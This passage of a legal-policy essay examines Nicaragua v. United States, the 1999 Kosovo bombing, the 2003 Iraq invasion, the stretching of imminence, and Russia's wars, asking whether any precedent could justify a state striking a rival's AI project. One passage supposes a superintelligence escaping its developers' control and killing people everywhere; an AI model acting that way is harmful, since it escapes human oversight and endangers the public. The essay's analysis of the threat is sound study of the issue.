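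Allied governments imposed no serious penalty on the United States. Britain told Washington that it deeply deplored the mining, according to press reports cited by the International Court of Justice, and other European allies also criticised it. But they were objecting to the mining itself, and when the United States cast its veto in October 1986, Britain and France did not vote for compliance with the judgment.

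### Defiance and influence

Sceptics see the case as near-perfect proof that law does not bind a great power. The United States lost on nearly every point, kept funding the Contras, vetoed enforcement and outlasted the government that had sued it. According to History News Network's *Letting the World Scream*, Reagan's officials turned the dispute to their advantage by telling American voters that the court was a political body hostile to the United States. Reagan won re-election in a landslide while the case was under way. Critics such as Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned that contempt for the law would damage American interests, but their protests had little effect.

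By ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, the United States gave up the ability to sue other accepting states on that basis. Its reputation may also have suffered, as the law professor Richard Gardner argued at the time. However, nobody has shown that other governments refused it valuable agreements because of the case, which is the kind of evidence Guzman's theory of reputation requires.

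Defenders of the judgment look for its influence in later legal arguments. In *Nicaragua v. US*, Appelbaum and Wippman (1986) called it a definitive ruling that no state, however powerful, may use force to change another's political structure. Both had represented Nicaragua and so had reason to praise the judgment, but the court's distinctions have remained in use. In 2026 Just Security applied them to the American case for war with Iran, noting that Iran's arming of militias was not enough by itself to attribute the militias' attacks to Iran.

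The United States' defence also supports this side. Reagan's officials gave political reasons for opposing the Sandinistas, including their ideology and their ties to Moscow, but offered only one legal justification, collective self-defence. The court took this as evidence that even the United States did not claim a general right to intervene in support of foreign rebels, so the breach did not become a precedent for one.

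The judgment made some excuses for force harder to defend and gave allies, courts and opposition politicians a standard for challenging them. But it did not stop the United States from funding the Contras in 1986, and a government planning to sabotage a rival's AI project could reasonably conclude from the case that it would survive losing in court.

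## Kosovo in 1999 and the phrase "illegal but legitimate"

The United States claimed self-defence when Nicaragua sued it. NATO, the Western military alliance, made no such claim when it bombed Yugoslavia in the spring of 1999 without authority from the Security Council. Its members said they were protecting the Albanian majority in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. An independent commission later called the bombing "illegal but legitimate". If that phrase describes a real category of force, a government with no legal defence for a strike on AI might still claim that the strike was legitimate.

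### Why NATO bypassed the Security Council

By 1999 Yugoslavia consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. Its leader, Slobodan Milošević, had stripped Kosovo of its autonomy about a decade earlier, and in 1998 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian guerrillas there and driving civilians from their homes. As Franchini and Tzanakopoulos recount in *The Kosovo Crisis*, the Security Council passed three resolutions under Chapter VII that year, in which it imposed an arms embargo, demanded a ceasefire and warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe". None authorised "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for permitting force. Russia and China said they had let the later two pass only because neither permitted force, and no other member contradicted them.

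Serbia withdrew some of its forces in October 1998 because NATO threatened to bomb, but the truce collapsed over the winter. In January Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak, and Milošević's government then refused to sign a settlement that Western governments and Russia had proposed at Rambouillet, in France. NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March until 10 June, when Yugoslav troops were withdrawing.

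NATO's governments expected Russia and China to veto any Council authorization, so they did not ask for one. They could have turned to the General Assembly under Uniting for Peace, the route the Council had used against Britain and France over Suez. But according to the Independent International Commission on Kosovo's *The Kosovo Report* (2000), they were unlikely to win the necessary two-thirds, because many non-Western states distrusted any claim to a right to intervene. NATO therefore faced a lack of broad support as well as the expected veto.

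### What the governments said in law

Only Britain and Belgium clearly claimed a legal right of humanitarian intervention, meaning the use of force to protect another state's people from their own government. George Robertson, the British defence secretary, told Parliament that such force was lawful as an "exceptional measure" when nothing else could avert an immediate and overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Kritsiotis (2000) notes in *The Kosovo Crisis and Nato's Application of Armed Force* that the Foreign Office had already sent its allies a memorandum with the same argument.

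Belgium gave the fullest argument at the International Court of Justice, where Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members in April 1999. It began with the Security Council's resolutions, which it called an "unchallengeable basis" for the intervention. It then argued that NATO was defending fundamental values and preventing a catastrophe that the Council had recognised. Belgium said such a rescue was not "against" Yugoslavia's territory or independence, so Article 2(4) did not forbid it. It cited precedents such as India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam's in Cambodia in 1978, and added a plea of necessity in case its other arguments failed.

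The argument about Article 2(4) relies on the narrow reading that the International Law Association's committee later rejected. The precedents are also weak because, as Franchini and Tzanakopoulos point out, the intervening states had almost always claimed self-defence at the time, whatever humanitarian reasons they also gave.

The United States told the court that a "number of factors" justified the bombing: the humanitarian catastrophe, the danger to neighbouring states, Yugoslavia's violations of humanitarian and human rights law, and the Council's resolutions. It did not say which was essential or what rule connected them. Michael Matheson, a former State Department Legal Adviser, later explained that this was deliberate. Many NATO governments, including the American one, had never accepted humanitarian intervention as a separate legal basis for force. A list of factors specific to Kosovo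 allowed them to act without creating a doctrine that others could misuse.

Other allies were just as wary of setting a precedent. France relied on Yugoslavia's breaches of Security Council resolutions and called the case exceptional. Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, told his parliament in October 1998 that NATO's decision "must not become a precedent". Like Chayes, who had kept Article 51 out of the American case over Cuba, these governments worried about who else might use their argument. Their concern for the ban on force affected how they explained the bombing but did not stop them from taking part.

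### The defeat of Russia's draft resolution

Two days after the bombing began, Russia, Belarus and India proposed a Security Council resolution calling the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the ban on force. The Council rejected the draft by 12 votes to 3, with only Russia, China and Namibia in favour. Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes, because the draft fell six votes short of the nine it required.

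Some lawyers read this vote as approval of the bombing. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos answer that when a resolution fails, the Council has decided nothing. Slovenia and Malaysia also had a narrower reason to vote against the draft, complaining that it ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. After the war the Council authorised a peacekeeping force and a UN administration for Kosovo, but it neither approved nor condemned the bombing.

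Opinion outside the Council was more hostile. A group of Latin American states said that NATO had breached the Charter, and in September 1999 a declaration by 132 developing countries rejected the supposed right of humanitarian intervention. The International Court of Justice said it was "profoundly concerned" about the use of force, but it dismissed Yugoslavia's cases for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the bombing was legal. NATO's members faced no sanctions or UN condemnation.

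### The Commission's reasoning

The Commission was an international panel backed by the Swedish prime minister, Göran Persson, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. It found that NATO had neither a claim of self-defence nor the Security Council's authority. Article 53 of the UN Charter lets regional organisations enforce the peace only if the Council agrees. The Charter also promotes human rights, but its drafters left those provisions vague and did not intend them to permit war.

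The Commission was also wary of the argument that the earlier resolutions had implicitly authorised force. If states could later treat a warning as permission to bomb, permanent members would start vetoing warnings.

The Commission called the bombing legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and because the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. The first reason fits poorly with the Commission's finding, elsewhere in its report, that NATO's mixture of threats and deadlines did not fully meet the duty to seek a peaceful settlement. The second judges the war by its result, which was mixed. The Commission estimated that about 10,000 people were killed during the bombing, most of them Kosovo Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces, and that some 863,000 fled or were driven out of the province. In its view, NATO did not provoke these attacks but created conditions that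 made them feasible. NATO's own bombs killed about 500 civilians. Afterwards, more than half of Kosovo's Serbs left, many of them under threat.

The Commission did not want "illegal but legitimate" to become a permanent category. It thought that a lasting gap between the two would either discourage governments from rescuing people or wear away the ban on force. It therefore proposed principles for the General Assembly to adopt as a declaration, with amendments to the Charter to follow. Every intervention would have to meet three threshold principles:

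- There are severe and sustained violations of human rights or humanitarian law, or a state has collapsed and its people are suffering greatly.
- The overriding aim is to protect the victims directly.
- The method is reasonably likely to end the catastrophe quickly, and it protects civilians and avoids punishing the target government.

Eight contextual principles would then raise or lower an intervention's legitimacy:

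- The interveners have made a serious attempt at a peaceful solution.
- Lack of the Council's approval is not decisive if a permanent member has used its veto, or is reasonably expected to, and an appeal to the General Assembly is impractical.
- Mediation, sanctions and other lesser measures have failed, and delay would make a catastrophe significantly more likely.
- Several countries have approved the action and are taking part.
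- No principal UN body has formally condemned it.
- The interveners obey the laws of war even more strictly than usual.
- They seek no territory or economic gain, and leave as soon as they can.
- They commit enough resources afterwards to rebuild the society.

Participants at the Commission's seminar in Johannesburg objected that such a framework would again let powerful states choose when to use force. The Commission conceded that states would apply the framework selectively and would not intervene where that risked a major war between nuclear powers.

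### A thin line, a new rule or an excuse

Most legal commentators agreed that the bombing was unlawful, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force*, the German international lawyer Simma (1999) argued that "only a thin red line" separated it from legality. In his view, NATO had tied its action to the Security Council's resolutions as closely as it could and had tried to act alone as little as possible. He was willing to tolerate a breach for reasons this strong, but only as an exception. He thought that NATO would undermine the whole system of collective security if it made such breaches a regular policy, and that governments could limit the damage by spelling out what made the case unusual.

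Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, did not think the line was thin. Cassese (1999), in *Ex iniuria ius oritur*, called the breach a radical departure from the Charter and doubted that it would remain an exception once powerful states had escaped the rules so easily. But he also thought that the bombing was morally justified, and that it might in time produce a new customary rule. He set six conditions for such a rule:

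1. Crimes against humanity are killing hundreds or thousands of people.
2. The government responsible refuses to co-operate with international bodies, or has collapsed and cannot stop the crimes.
3. Disagreement or a veto has paralysed the Council.
4. Every peaceful option that the urgency allows has failed.
5. A group of states acts, and most UN members at least do not oppose it.
6. The force is limited to stopping the atrocities.

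Later the same year, after more governments had reacted, Cassese concluded that it was too early to say such a rule had emerged.

Cassese's approach would at least put the exception into a rule that other states could examine. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, observed in *The Lady Doth Protest Too Much* (2002) that most international lawyers approved of the bombing, although most also thought it incompatible with a strict reading of the Charter. He was troubled by how readily they had turned to ethics, and warned that this had often involved a "shallow and dangerous moralisation". If it became general, international law would serve the foreign policy of whoever held power. His warning is hard to dismiss, because no court or vote settles whether a war is legitimate. A government can choose its own moral standard, but when it is accused of breaking the law, it has to defend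 its conduct under a text that other states helped to write.

Other lawyers tried to give the phrase a stricter legal meaning by separating justifications from excuses. A justified act is not wrongful, while an excused act remains wrongful but the person who did it escapes some or all of the blame. Vidmar (2015), in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, borrows Vaughan Lowe's example of emergency drivers rushing to a hospital. The law can permit them to exceed the speed limit, which is a justification, or keep the limit and decline to prosecute them, which is an excuse.

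Vidmar argues that self-defence after an armed attack and force authorised by the Security Council are justified, while humanitarian intervention, and perhaps force against an imminent attack, could at most be excused as necessity. A plea of necessity requires a "grave and imminent peril" that the state has no other way to avert. One advantage of this scheme is that excused force is still unlawful, so it should not count as evidence of a new right.

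The articles on state responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, are a serious obstacle to this approach because they do not let necessity excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which states may never depart. Vidmar accepts that the ban on unlawful force is such a norm, but responds that states and UN bodies have sometimes excused unlawful force anyway.

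The legal scholar Anthea Roberts raised the more practical objection that domestic courts can examine each excuse and refuse the next one, but few international disputes reach a judge. States also make customary law partly through their conduct, so a breach that they tolerate can become a precedent whatever they call it. The later use of Kosovo supports her argument. NATO's governments insisted that the intervention was a special case, but advocates of looser rules have cited it ever since, and Russia later echoed NATO's humanitarian language over Crimea.

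### The World Summit and Syria

After Kosovo, states accepted the idea of protecting people from their own governments, but not the proposed exception to the Council's authority. In 2001, an international commission initiated by Canada developed the "responsibility to protect". It held that outsiders should act when a state cannot or will not protect its people, but should always seek the Council's authorisation before using force. At the 2005 World Summit, the UN's members endorsed collective action to protect populations, through the Council and under Chapter VII. Their text recognised no right to intervene without the Council's authorisation. A 2026 commentary published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Whither International Law After Iran and Venezuela?*, reports that the vast majority of international lawyers still reject such a right and regard the Kosovo intervention as a violation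 of international law.

Britain continued to claim a legal right of humanitarian intervention. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the government published a legal position that it could strike Syria without Security Council authorization, although MPs then voted against taking part. The Attorney General repeated the claim in January 2017. Three months later, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in response to another chemical attack. Most legal commentators called that strike unlawful, but most governments other than Russia avoided taking a clear position on its legality.

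In April 2018 Britain acted on its doctrine of humanitarian intervention when it joined the United States and France in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites, including a research centre in Damascus. The bombing resembles a strike on AI more closely than Kosovo does, because it targeted weapons facilities to prevent future attacks. But the Syrian government had already used chemical weapons on civilians, and Britain's legal case began with those deaths.

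### Whether the formula fits a strike on AI

A government planning to bomb a permanent member's AI project would easily satisfy one of the Commission's principles, the expectation of a veto, but the others are much harder to meet.

NATO was responding both to atrocities that monitors had documented and to a forecast. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo found that violence in early 1999 was considerably lower than it had been the previous summer, and that NATO acted largely on what it feared Milošević would do next. NATO based that fear on the expulsions of 1998 and the earlier war in Bosnia, so outsiders could compare the forecast with what Milošević had already done. An attack on an AI project would also respond to a forecast, but nobody has a comparable record of what superintelligent systems do.

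Training a model is also neither a sustained violation of human rights nor the collapse of a state, so a strike would fail the first threshold principle. Cassese would exclude such a strike too, because he ruled out force in a slowly unfolding crisis that diplomacy might still resolve. If a government were already using an AI system to massacre its people, this conclusion could change, but the reason to intervene would then be the massacre.

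The most persuasive way to extend the formula to AI is to treat humanity as the population in danger. A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control might kill people everywhere, including in the country that built it, so destroying it early could count as a rescue. This argument is strong if the danger is loss of control, but very weak if the danger is that the rival will become more powerful, since the attacker would then be protecting its own position. In practice a government would probably have both fears, and outsiders would struggle to tell which one had led it to attack.

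One useful sign would be whether the attacker had stopped its own equivalent project, because a state that bombs a rival's data centre while training a similar model is not protecting humanity from such models. The plea of necessity leads to a similar result. It is broader than the Commission's test because it covers a state's own essential interests, but a state that contributed to the danger cannot invoke it. Two governments racing to build superintelligence would both have contributed, so neither could rely on the plea.

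Yugoslavia was also too weak to threaten NATO's cities, and NATO lost no one to enemy fire. China or the United States could respond to a strike with nuclear weapons. Cassese warned that even a humanitarian intervention could cause an "extremely dangerous armed conflict" if a permanent member felt its strategic interests were at stake. This risk affects a strike's legitimacy as well as its prudence, because an attack that is likely to start a nuclear war is not the lesser evil. A supporter of the strike could reply that human extinction would be worse than any war. That reply holds only if extinction is likely without the strike and the strike would prevent it. Bombing a few data centres might only delay the project.

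If the danger of retaliation counts against legitimacy, the same AI project would be a more legitimate target in a small country without nuclear weapons than in China. O'Connell blames this kind of double standard for the ban's decline.

The decision over Kosovo was also collective. NATO needed the consent of all 19 members, and Greece, which opposed the bombing, could have blocked it. Wippman's *Kosovo and the Limits of International Law* contrasts this with most earlier humanitarian interventions, in which a single state had entered a neighbouring country. The United States might find partners for an attack on a Chinese project, but Cassese's rule would exclude a dominant power acting alone or with one client or ally, and would require most UN members not to object. The Commission's principle about formal condemnation would provide little protection against an attacker with a veto. A surprise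 attack or covert sabotage would be even harder to defend as a collective decision, since most governments could not examine the evidence until afterwards.

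## The invasion of Iraq and the stretching of imminence after 2002

NATO bombed Yugoslavia without claiming self-defence, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the administration of George W. Bush tried to widen the right of self-defence. Its *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 argued that the United States had to adapt the concept of an imminent threat to new enemies and weapons. Six months later, American and British forces invaded Iraq, which their governments accused of hiding weapons of mass destruction. But the two governments' legal case for the invasion rested mainly on old Security Council resolutions.

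### The 2002 strategy

The strategy accepted that lawyers had usually looked for a visible sign of attack, such as an army mobilising, but gave two reasons for requiring less. Terrorists and "rogue states" might attack without warning, using weapons they could hide and deliver secretly, so nobody would see a mobilisation. The threat of retaliation, which had restrained the Soviet Union, was also less likely to deter leaders who gambled with their people's lives. The strategy concluded that the case for acting first grew stronger as the threat grew, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

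The first reason also underlies the timing argument for striking an AI project early. The second is much weaker when applied to China, which has been deterred by nuclear weapons for decades and has a lot to lose.

The strategy called all this pre-emption. O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, objected that it stretched the word to cover preventive war. The administration's own lawyers read the doctrine more narrowly. William Taft, the State Department's Legal Adviser, wrote that a state could act first only after exhausting peaceful remedies and "in the face of overwhelming evidence of an imminent threat". Stromseth (2003), in *Law and Force After Iraq*, quotes this reading but points out that senior officials had described the doctrine in broader terms. In *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, Taft and Buchwald (2003) went further and wrote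 that a state may not strike another merely because it "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it". By that standard, a government could not strike a rival merely because it feared what the rival might do with a future AI model.

### The argument from old resolutions

In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council passed Resolution 678, which gave states helping Kuwait the authority to use "all necessary means" to free the country and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, including Iraqi disarmament. In Resolution 1441, passed unanimously in November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms, offered it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences".

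American and British lawyers based what they called the revival argument on these resolutions. They argued that the ceasefire had suspended the 1990 permission to use force without ending it, so a serious Iraqi breach brought the permission back. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 March 2003* (2003), the American ambassador justified the invasion by citing Iraq's "continued material breaches". According to O'Connell, the letter also referred to defending the United States, but Stromseth notes that it did not invoke Article 51. Britain and Australia did not claim self-defence either.

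The argument had been made before. When American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993 after earlier breaches, the UN Secretary-General said that Resolution 678 gave them a mandate. Taft and Buchwald add that the word "cease-fire" implies that one side may resume fighting if the other breaks the terms.

O'Connell set out the main objections in an addendum to *Armed Force in Iraq* by Kirgis (2003). Security Council resolutions are orders, and a breach does not cancel them, though it might cancel a treaty. The United States and Britain had treated Resolution 687 as binding for twelve years despite repeated Iraqi breaches. The 1990 authorization covered freeing Kuwait, not replacing Iraq's government.

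The most serious weakness concerned who could decide that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. Under Resolution 1441, the Council would meet to "consider" any further breach. France and Russia had wanted the word "decide", and the Americans and British treated France and Russia's failure to get it as proof that no decision was necessary. But on this reading two members could go to war on the Council's behalf even if most of the others objected. Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution, then withdrew it for lack of votes. Kirgis observed that critics could treat the attempt as an admission that the sponsors needed one, though the sponsors could reply that they were only trying to work within the system.

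Hathaway and Patrick conclude that the invasion clearly violated the Charter, and most international lawyers agree. The argument that an old Council authorisation could be revived would not help a state planning to bomb an AI project, since the Council has never authorised force against one.

### The British Attorney General's change of view

Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General in Tony Blair's government, was at first "not at all optimistic" about acting without a further resolution, as he put it in November 2002, according to *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of Sir John Chilcot's 2016 Iraq Inquiry report. Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, told him that Resolution 1441 basically meant "comply or else". Lord Goldsmith answered that the question was who would decide the "or else". In December officials formally asked for his advice, but told him not to give it yet.

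He moved towards the revival argument early in 2003, after Britain's UN ambassador and American officials told him how they had negotiated Resolution 1441. On 7 March he sent Blair a long written opinion. In it he ruled out self-defence and humanitarian intervention as legal grounds for war, and said that changing Iraq's government could not be the objective. He found a "reasonable case" that the resolution had revived the permission to use force, but advised that a further resolution was the safest course and that a court might well disagree with him. Britain had very little evidence that France had accepted the American reading of the resolution, beyond a couple of telegrams and what the Americans said. Blair would also need "hard evidence" that Iraq was not complying, and the UN weapons inspectors' views would be highly significant.

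British custom required only a reasonable legal case for using force, and earlier Attorneys General had approved force on that basis, including over Kosovo. But the head of the armed forces, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, wanted a plain yes or no, partly because Britain had joined the International Criminal Court. A senior government lawyer asked for the same on behalf of the civil service. On 13 March Lord Goldsmith told his staff that the "better view" was that the invasion would be lawful. He later told the inquiry that he had found no new legal argument and was answering a different question.

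His conclusion still depended on Iraq having committed further breaches. On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that it had, and a private secretary replied the next day that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". The reply did not mention the inspectors, and the inquiry could not tell what grounds Blair had relied on.

On 17 March Lord Goldsmith gave Parliament an answer that set out the revival argument in eight short steps and left out every doubt in his opinion of 7 March. The Cabinet received the same text that afternoon and hardly discussed it. None of the ministers who had read the longer opinion asked why his view had changed.

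Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned the next day. In her letter, reprinted as *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (2005), she wrote that an unlawful use of force on such a scale "amounts to the crime of aggression". The government released the letter two years later but withheld a passage saying that Lord Goldsmith had seemed to share her office's view until 7 March. Channel 4 News obtained the missing passage. In the Lords debate that followed (Lords Hansard, *Iraq*, 2005), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Thomas of Gresford asked what had happened between 7 and 17 March that could have changed the Attorney General's opinion.

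Chilcot did not rule on the war's legality, which he said only a recognised court could do. But he called the way the government had settled on a legal basis "far from satisfactory", according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*. The inquiry found that nobody had misled the Cabinet on 17 March, but said ministers should have received full written advice, including the arguments against.

### What the demand for a legal opinion changed

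The lawyers had some effect on how Britain prepared. The government described its aim as disarming Iraq, because its legal case did not cover overthrowing Saddam Hussein for its own sake. It also delayed its formal reply to an American request to use bases at Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, after the Foreign Office warned that Britain would be responsible for any unlawful American action it knowingly assisted. Britain agreed to the request on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

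A refusal from Lord Goldsmith could have had a much larger effect. Boyce told the inquiry he had always made clear that he needed a good legal basis, so a refusal would have left Blair to overrule the head of the armed forces or keep British troops out of the invasion. In a note of 11 March, Straw had already told Blair that Britain could stay out of the invasion and still offer intelligence, bases, and troops for the aftermath. Straw understood that the United States could quickly change its plan to do without British forces. British lawyers might therefore have kept their own army out of the invasion, but they probably could not have prevented the war.

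Eden avoided his Attorney General in 1956, whereas Blair's government could not act without a legal opinion. Koh's theory predicts this dependence on official procedure. But the outcome better fits Hurd's idea of law as a licence, because the opinion did not change the plan and gave commanders the assurance they needed to carry it out. If an American strike on a Chinese AI project depended on bases in Britain or Japan, lawyers there would have a similar chance to obstruct it, but would probably face similar pressure not to.

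### Imminence from 2004 to 2017

In 2004 the UN's High-level Panel accepted force against imminent attacks but rejected the broader doctrine of 2002. It said, for example, that a state could not on its own authority attack another that acquired the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

Later changes came mostly from fighting terrorists. In 2012 Sir Daniel Bethlehem, a former Legal Adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups, drawing on discussions among officials from several governments. He listed five factors for judging whether an attack is imminent:

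- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
- the likelihood of later chances to act effectively with less harm to others

Bethlehem added that a state need not know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take, provided it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for believing that one is imminent. The State Department's Legal Adviser endorsed his approach in April 2016, and the Obama administration included the factors in a published account of its legal framework that December. The British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, adopted them for Britain in January 2017 in *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*.

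| Document | What it adds | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| American strategy, 2002 | Hidden weapons and the size of the danger can justify acting despite uncertainty about time and place | Pre-emption as a pretext for aggression |
| UN panel, 2004 | States take evidence of more distant threats to the Security Council | Preventive force without the Council |
| Bethlehem, 2012 | Five factors, of which timing is only one | A finding of imminence without an objective basis |
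| American framework, 2016 | No new test of imminence before each strike once lawful hostilities with an armed group are under way | A first strike without an actual or imminent attack |
| British speech, 2017 | Whether this is the last clear opportunity, and whether anything else could credibly prevent the attack | Force to stop a threat from "materialising in the first place" |

The Bethlehem factors loosen Webster's test by letting an attack count as imminent even if it is not about to happen. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* argued that Wright failed to separate two very different interpretations of imminence and left the British position less clear than before. Wright insisted that Britain was only applying existing law to terrorists, but acknowledged that some states feared aggressive neighbours would abuse it.

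### An AI project six months from completion

Suppose American intelligence agencies report that China will finish training a superintelligent system in six months, and that no American attack could disable it after that. The government's lawyers work through Bethlehem's list.

Two of the factors favour a strike. The harm could be enormous, since such a system might defeat a country's defences entirely. If the report is right, there will also be no later chance to act, which closely fits Wright's question about the last clear opportunity.

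The other factors count against it. The report forecasts the end of a training run in six months and does not mention an attack. The probability of an attack depends on what Chinese leaders intend, and building a powerful system is poor evidence of that, because they might want it for commerce, research or deterrence. There is also no continuing pattern of armed activity, as there would be with a terrorist group that had already carried out several bombings. Six months leaves time for talks, inspections or sanctions, so the government would struggle to show that force was its only option.

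Bethlehem did not say how much weight each factor should carry. A determined lawyer could argue that the possible harm is so large that even a small probability of attack justifies a strike, which is close to the reasoning of the 2002 strategy. The British position rules out that argument more clearly than the factors do, because bombing an unfinished model would be an attempt to stop a threat from materialising. The factors were also written to cover armed groups, which may have no territory to lose and no government to negotiate with, whereas China has both.

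The case would be stronger if the United States had intercepted an order to use the system against American forces as soon as it was ready. There would then be a planned attack, and the dispute would be about timing and alternatives. But the evidence would have to be very good. Iraq turned out not to have the weapons stockpiles its invaders had described, and inspectors could at least physically search for those.

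### What the war cost in allied support

The United States suffered its most concrete setback in Turkey. It wanted to send up to 62,000 troops through the country to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted 264 to 250 for the plan, but 19 abstentions left it short of the required majority. Turkey's constitution lets parliament admit foreign troops only in cases that are legitimate under international law, and President Ahmet Necdet Sezer had argued that this required another UN resolution.

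That is unusually direct evidence that law affected a military plan. However, most Turks opposed the war, and many feared that it would lead to a Kurdish state on their border. On 20 March the same parliament let American aircraft cross Turkish airspace, although the Council had not authorised anything in the meantime. The Americans sent the division meant for the northern front to Kuwait instead, and captured Baghdad on 9 April before most of the division could join the fighting.

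Other allies also gave less than they had in the Gulf War of 1991, which the Council had authorised. Foreign governments paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 war cost the United States. In 2003 the United States paid nearly all of its own costs, and only Britain, with about 46,000 troops, made a large contribution to the invasion force. Alexander Thompson's *Channels of Power* (2009) attributes much of the difference to the Council, whose approval reassures other governments that an intervention has limited aims. But Iraq had conquered Kuwait in 1990, and the Gulf states that paid most of the 1991 costs had good reason to fear that they would be next.

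India is a better test because it told Washington in July 2003 that it could consider sending troops if there were an explicit UN mandate. In October the UN Security Council authorised a multinational force for Iraq, but India still sent no troops. Its legal objection may have been sincere in July, but it was also a polite way to refuse.

Foreign opinion of the United States fell sharply. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of people with a favourable view of the country dropped from 63 per cent in 2002 to 31 per cent in March 2003 in France, and from 61 to 25 per cent in Germany. The war's failure cannot explain these falls, because they came before the occupation went wrong and before anyone knew that the weapons did not exist. By May, after the quick victory, the figures had risen to 43 per cent in France and 45 per cent in Germany. The legality of the invasion had not changed, so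 people were evidently responding to more than the law.

Using surveys from 58 countries, the political scientists Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi (2012) concluded that public views of American foreign policy had a large effect on whether a government committed troops to Iraq in 2003, even after allowing for its military and economic ties. Their study separates opinion from the war's later failure, but not from people's other reasons for disliking the war. Stromseth suggests that people who told pollsters they wanted UN approval may have cared more about having allies than about the Charter, although legal arguments were especially prominent in Britain.

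Governments that had opposed the war refused to help with it, but a sceptic would point out that no state imposed sanctions on the United States or Britain. In May 2003 the Security Council, including France and Russia, voted 14 to 0 for Resolution 1483, which recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers without approving the invasion.

Such refusals matter most to a state that needs help. The United States wanted to use Turkish territory and to have other countries contribute troops and money because it meant to conquer and occupy Iraq, a country of about 25 million people. Destroying a few data centres with missiles, or disabling them by sabotage, would require far less from allies, so a government could expect to lose less by acting without them.

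## Russia's wars and its use of Western precedents

Russia opposed both the bombing of Yugoslavia and the invasion of Iraq, and later cited them when it used force itself. It fought Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine on a far larger scale in 2022. If the Western wars made the Russian ones more likely, a government thinking of bombing a rival's AI project should consider that its strike could make later attacks by other states more likely too.

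### What Russia argued in each war

In August 2008 Georgian forces attacked the main town of South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Russia had peacekeepers. Russia drove them out and advanced well into Georgia. Russian officials accused Georgia of genocide and mentioned the responsibility to protect. But when an EU fact-finding mission asked for their legal case, they relied only on self-defence against attacks on Russian peacekeepers and citizens, according to Corten and Koutroulis's *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine* (2023). The mission accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers but found that much of the campaign went far beyond that. Later that month Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region, as states, six months after the United States and many European governments had recognised Kosovo.

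Kosovo became central to Russia's case in 2014. Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea, and the local authorities held a hurried referendum on joining Russia. Two days later, President Vladimir Putin told parliament that Crimea was following a precedent that Western governments "had made with their own hands" (TASS, *Putin says Crimean referendum follows Kosovo precedent*, 2014). He also accused them of preferring "might-makes-right law", citing Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Showing Resolve Signs Crimean Treaty*.

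The American law professor Burke-White, in *Crimea and the International Legal Order*, argued that Russia had cleverly exploited the tension between a people's right to self-determination and the ban on taking territory by force. Kosovo was a weak precedent for taking Crimea by force. The International Court of Justice had advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence broke no rule of international law, but it distinguished that declaration from those connected with an unlawful use of force. NATO members had bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council authorization, but none annexed Kosovo.

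Russia claimed that its 2022 invasion of Ukraine was collective self-defence. On 21 February it recognised two separatist "people's republics" in eastern Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, and the next day it ratified mutual assistance treaties with them. On 24 February Putin announced the invasion "in line with Article 51 of Chapter VII of the UN Charter", according to Interfax's *Putin announces special military operation over situation in Donbas*. Russia sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter with Putin's speech attached, saying that the republics had asked for help.

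No other state had recognised either republic. Corten and Koutroulis also found that the argument contradicted itself on timing. Russia said that Ukrainian atrocities had given the two regions a right to secede, so the atrocities must have happened before the regions became states. But Russia also counted the same atrocities as the armed attack on those states, which could only have happened afterwards. Even if the republics had been states under attack, defending them would not have justified an advance on Kyiv.

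Putin's speech also described a future danger to Russia itself. He said a confrontation was "only a matter of time" and that Ukraine's leaders now wanted nuclear weapons. Corten and Koutroulis question whether this was a legal claim or only a political one. But in September Putin called the invasion "pre-emptive", and Allison (2023), in *Russia's Case for War against Ukraine*, found that some of Putin's statements amounted to a case for preventive war. Of Russia's arguments, this claim of future danger is the closest to a case for bombing an unfinished AI system.

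| Russian argument | Western argument it resembles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2008: defending peacekeepers and citizens, with talk of genocide | Rescuing civilians in Kosovo | NATO did not claim self-defence |
| Crimea, 2014: self-determination | Recognising Kosovo's independence | Russia annexed the territory |
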